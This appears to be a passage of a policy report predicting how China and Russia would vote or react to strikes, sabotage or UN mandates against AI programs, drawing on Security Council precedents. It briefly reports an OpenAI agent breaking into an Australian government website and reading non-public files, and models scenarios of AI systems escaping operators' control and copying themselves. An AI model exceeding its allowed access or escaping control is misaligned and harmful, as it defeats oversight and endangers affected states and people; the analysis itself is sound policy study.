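The full texts of China's and Russia's July 2023 speeches do not mention attacks on AI facilities, and neither do press summaries of their later speeches. Their answer to a proposal like MAIM therefore has to be inferred from these broader positions and from their votes on other dangers.

### What the AI companies and Washington told the Council

France convened the session of 23 September 2026 and invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. Bengio told the Council that "The dangers are real and imminent", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and agreements on making AI safe by design, though a government pleading self-defence for a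 strike might well quote his word "imminent". Amodei wanted common testing standards, ways to verify states' commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) covers all four briefings and mentions no request for force.

The United States rejected even a global regulator. According to Xinhua, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to press pause. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that the American delegate had gone further a year earlier, listing "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endangered progress. The American government could change its mind, but if it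 bombed a Chinese data centre to save humanity, Fu could quote these statements against it.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

Xi visited the White House the day after the Council met. He said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The dialogue's name is a little misleading, because Trump and his officials call AI in general "superintelligence".

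In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the American and Chinese governments to compare methods of testing advanced AI models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel for quickly warning each other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the countries' differences and said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen.

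Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes and that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is not clear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue.

None of these accounts mentions a right to inspect the other side's programs, let alone disable one. The warning channel could still help in an emergency. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the strikes on Syria in 2018, Washington and Moscow argued about the evidence in public while American forces prepared to attack. If an AI system escaped its operators, Chinese officials could at least ask the Americans privately what they knew.

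### If the United States struck a Chinese program

Suppose American missiles destroyed a Chinese data centre, and Washington said the model being trained there endangered everyone. The predictions for this case and the next two are inferences from past votes and statements, not announced policy. High confidence means a chance of about nine in ten or better, medium means about two in three, and low means only slightly better than even.

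| Measure against the Chinese program | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| American force without the Council | Condemns it as aggression and claims a right of self-defence (high) | Condemns it but does not join the fighting (high) |
| Force authorised by the Council | Vetoes (high) | Votes against (high) |
| Council sanctions | Vetoes (high) | Votes against (high) |
| Force with the target's consent | Refuses to consent (high) | Does not object if China has agreed (medium) |

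The closest precedent for how Russia might respond is its reaction to the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. It condemned them and went to the Council, but did not fight for its partner. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was still complaining at the UN that attacks on Iranian sites under IAEA safeguards had irreparably damaged the agency's credibility, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. He could make a similar complaint about an attack on an AI facility that had let inspectors in. Russia's 2001 friendship treaty with China provides for consultations when either feels threatened, but does not oblige them to defend each other.

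Russian leaders might privately feel some relief, because a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence would leave Russia weak too. But the strike would leave the United States with the best remaining program, and they would probably like that even less.

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake. China did not believe this, but it did no more than protest and suspend contacts, and it later accepted compensation. A deliberate attack on a major project inside China would be much harder to settle. Whether China would respond with missiles, hacking or economic pressure is uncertain, but it would almost certainly reject the claim that the attack was for its own people's good.

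If the Americans corrupted a training run instead, China might not notice, or might prefer not to admit that it had happened. In October 2025 its security ministry publicly accused the American National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, but did not treat the hacking as an act of war. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an inquiry, and only Brazil and China voted with it. If China discovered sabotage, it would therefore most likely respond with a public accusation and a request for an inquiry (medium confidence).

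### If the Council had to vote on a permanent member's program

China and Russia would each veto force against their own programs. Russia would probably also vote against force on a Chinese program, as the two have voted together over Syria, North Korea and Iran. China has supported Russia less consistently, abstaining on the drafts about Crimea in 2014 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But those drafts did not authorise anyone to attack Russia, and China would probably vote against one that did (medium confidence).

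An American program is a more interesting test, because China and Russia could vote for action knowing that the United States would veto it. A real incident might give them grounds. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. Suppose a much worse intrusion damaged hospitals or power stations in several countries, and some of them asked the Council to authorise strikes on the company's data centres.

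China and Russia probably would not vote for force (medium confidence). The vote could not stop the program, and it would give other states a precedent to cite against a Chinese or Russian program. They would be more likely to support an investigation, as both did in 2022 over the alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine. Russia might also support sanctions to make the United States veto them, while China would be more cautious because its companies could be sanctioned next (low confidence, since the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member).

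After a veto, China or Russia might try to sabotage the American program by hacking. This would not show that it accepted the humanity-protective argument, because a state that acts secretly and denies responsibility needs no public justification.

The General Assembly offers a way around the Security Council veto, but neither China nor Russia would accept it (high confidence). In February 1951, the Assembly found that the People's Republic of China, then excluded from the UN, had committed aggression in Korea, and it asked states to keep helping the UN forces fighting there. The Soviet Union denied that the Assembly had the right to play such a role.

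China and Russia could also consent in advance by treaty. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another, though no member has ever used this power. China might accept a similar rule for large AI programs if the United States did too (low confidence). Russia is less likely to, because it opposes supranational oversight. Neither would agree in advance to let foreign aircraft bomb its data centres (high confidence).

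### If operators lost control in a smaller state

China and Russia would have the most reason to accept force if the program was in a smaller state and its operators had lost control of it. The force would not be aimed at either of them, and the program might be attacking computers in both countries.

| Measure against the program | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Force with the government's consent | Abstains, or votes yes if the UN is in charge (high) | The same (high) |
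| Council sanctions, including cutting data links | Supports them or abstains (medium) | Abstains, unless the government is a partner (low) |
| Force authorised by the Council without consent | Abstains if the neighbours want it and the evidence is shared (low) | Abstains only if it has no ties to the government (low) |
| American force without the Council | Criticises it (medium) | Condemns it (high) |

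The votes on foreign forces from Mali to Gaza support the prediction about consent. In January 2022, Russia also led troops into Kazakhstan after the president asked for help against violent unrest. A government that could not stop an AI system would probably welcome help, and a small team might only need to cut the power and remove the hardware. China and Russia would ask who commanded the team and who kept the model, and they would probably abstain if the United States did both.

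Sanctions usually aim to change a government's mind, so they would achieve little if the government already wanted to stop the system. But Article 41 of the Charter also lets the Council order states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could tell every state to cut its data links with the country, which might help to contain the system without force. China and Russia supported strong measures against North Korea until 2017, though they have been less willing since. Russia might also dislike the precedent. In 2019 it passed a law to keep its own internet running if somebody cut Russia off.

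China and Russia's response is hardest to predict when force would be used against the government's wishes. China's abstention on Libya shows that it can let such a resolution pass when the neighbours ask for it. But China and Russia both vetoed the Hormuz draft, although Iran's neighbours wanted it. Their relations with that government would probably matter more than how dangerous the system was, unless the system was already doing damage in China or Russia.

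An American strike without any mandate would draw the usual protests. If the strike were small and quick, and plainly ended the danger, China might criticise it once and drop the matter. The Security Council's silence over Israel's 2007 raid on Syria is only a weak precedent.

### Would fear of AI outweigh the lesson of Libya?

Stopping superintelligence is a much vaguer aim than stopping a column of tanks. After destroying one data centre, the attackers could argue for bombing chip factories and power stations, and eventually for removing the leaders who had ordered the work, much as NATO widened its targets in Libya. China has more to fear from this than it did in 2011, when its situation was remote from Gaddafi's, because its AI program would be among the first that anyone considered attacking.

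On the other hand, Gaddafi never threatened Beijing or Moscow, while an uncontrolled AI system might. Both governments have accepted an American war when they felt endangered by the same enemy. In 2001 China was worried about Uighur militants, and Russia had been fighting Islamists in Chechnya. On 12 September they voted for Resolution 1368, in which the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence after the attacks on New York and Washington. They did not oppose the invasion of Afghanistan that followed, although it overthrew the government in Kabul. Russia shared intelligence and put up with American bases in Central Asia.

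The comparison is limited because nearly 3,000 people had died, only three states had ever recognised the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, and Russia was already arming the Taliban's opponents. An AI disaster of that size might produce similar agreement. But those who want to strike AI programs mostly want to do so before any disaster, based on a forecast, and the record on Iraq and Iran suggests that China and Russia would refuse to agree (high confidence). Their speeches about human control do not weaken that prediction much, because they could act on the same fear by warning each other, testing models or shutting down systems at home.

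### Would they plead self-defence instead?

If China or Russia decided that a foreign AI program had to be stopped by force, it would probably claim self-defence (medium confidence). A state can do that without accepting that anyone may use force to protect humanity, so it can still object when another state makes that argument.

Russia has already made this argument about a smaller state that could not control a danger on its territory. In September 2002 Putin wrote to the UN that Georgia was failing to stop Chechen fighters in the Pankisi Gorge from attacking Russia, and he reserved the right to act under Article 51. Russia could make nearly the same argument about AI agents. But when the United States used similar reasoning to bomb Islamic State in Syria in 2014, Russia objected that the bombing needed the Syrian government's consent. So Russia would probably use this argument near its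 own borders and reject it elsewhere.

China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a "self-defensive counterattack", so it too has read self-defence broadly. More recently it has been stricter. In an informal Council discussion in 2021, it said that a state needs the territorial government's consent before using force there against armed groups. Its 2005 position paper also opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51, which would be hard to reconcile with attacking an AI program that had not yet harmed anyone. China would be more likely to pressure the territorial government into consenting and then present what followed as cooperation (medium confidence). It treated the consent that Sudan and Syria gave under pressure as sufficient.

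### Which mandate terms would answer their complaints?

In the smaller-state case, whether China and Russia abstained or vetoed might depend on the wording of the mandate. The Council has passed at least one text close to what they seem to want, Resolution 1816 of June 2008, which let foreign navies enter Somali waters to fight pirates. The Council required the Somali government's consent, limited the permission to six months, asked states to report on what they had done, and stated that the resolution did not create customary law. China and Russia both voted for it, and Chinese warships joined the patrols that winter.

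A mandate against an AI program could list its targets by location. The attackers would then need another vote before they bombed a chip factory or the national grid, which would answer both Churkin's 2011 question about limits and Fu's complaint about a "blank check" for Haiti. But if the system could copy itself to other computers, the list might be out of date within hours. It might help to borrow a procedure from the Council's sanctions committees, which add a name to a list if no member objects before a deadline. For AI, the deadline could be very short. China or Russia could still object, which would give them the control they lacked over the Libya operation, but the attackers might lose time they could not spare.

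An end date, which Resolution 1973 lacked, would be easier to write. Destroying one facility should take days, so a mandate of two or three weeks would allow enough time for that but very little for a wider war.

Reports to the Council would not be enough, because the states that bombed Libya also had to report. China and Russia have more reason to want a say before the attack begins, which the Mali resolution promised them. The Council could also ask inspectors from several countries, including China and Russia, to confirm that the operators had lost control of an AI system. The same inspectors could later certify that the system had stopped, which would end the authority to use force. But inspectors who could safely enter the building could probably switch off the power themselves.

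The text should also forbid states from removing the government or arming its opponents. The attackers would lose little by accepting this if the government feared the system as much as they did. But if the government was running the program on purpose, the attackers would be tempted to remove the government, as in Libya.

China would probably also ask that states enforcing a limit on AI observe the limit themselves, a term it had no reason to want over Libya. Its diplomats have complained about discriminatory rules at nearly every Council meeting on AI. The United States might find this term harder to accept than any restriction on the bombing, since it has told the Council that it sees no reason to pause.

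China and Russia would probably abstain at most, even on a carefully worded resolution, as they did on the Haiti and Gaza mandates despite their end dates. Better terms could help if both governments feared the system and did not want to protect the state hosting it, but no wording would be enough if the program were in China.
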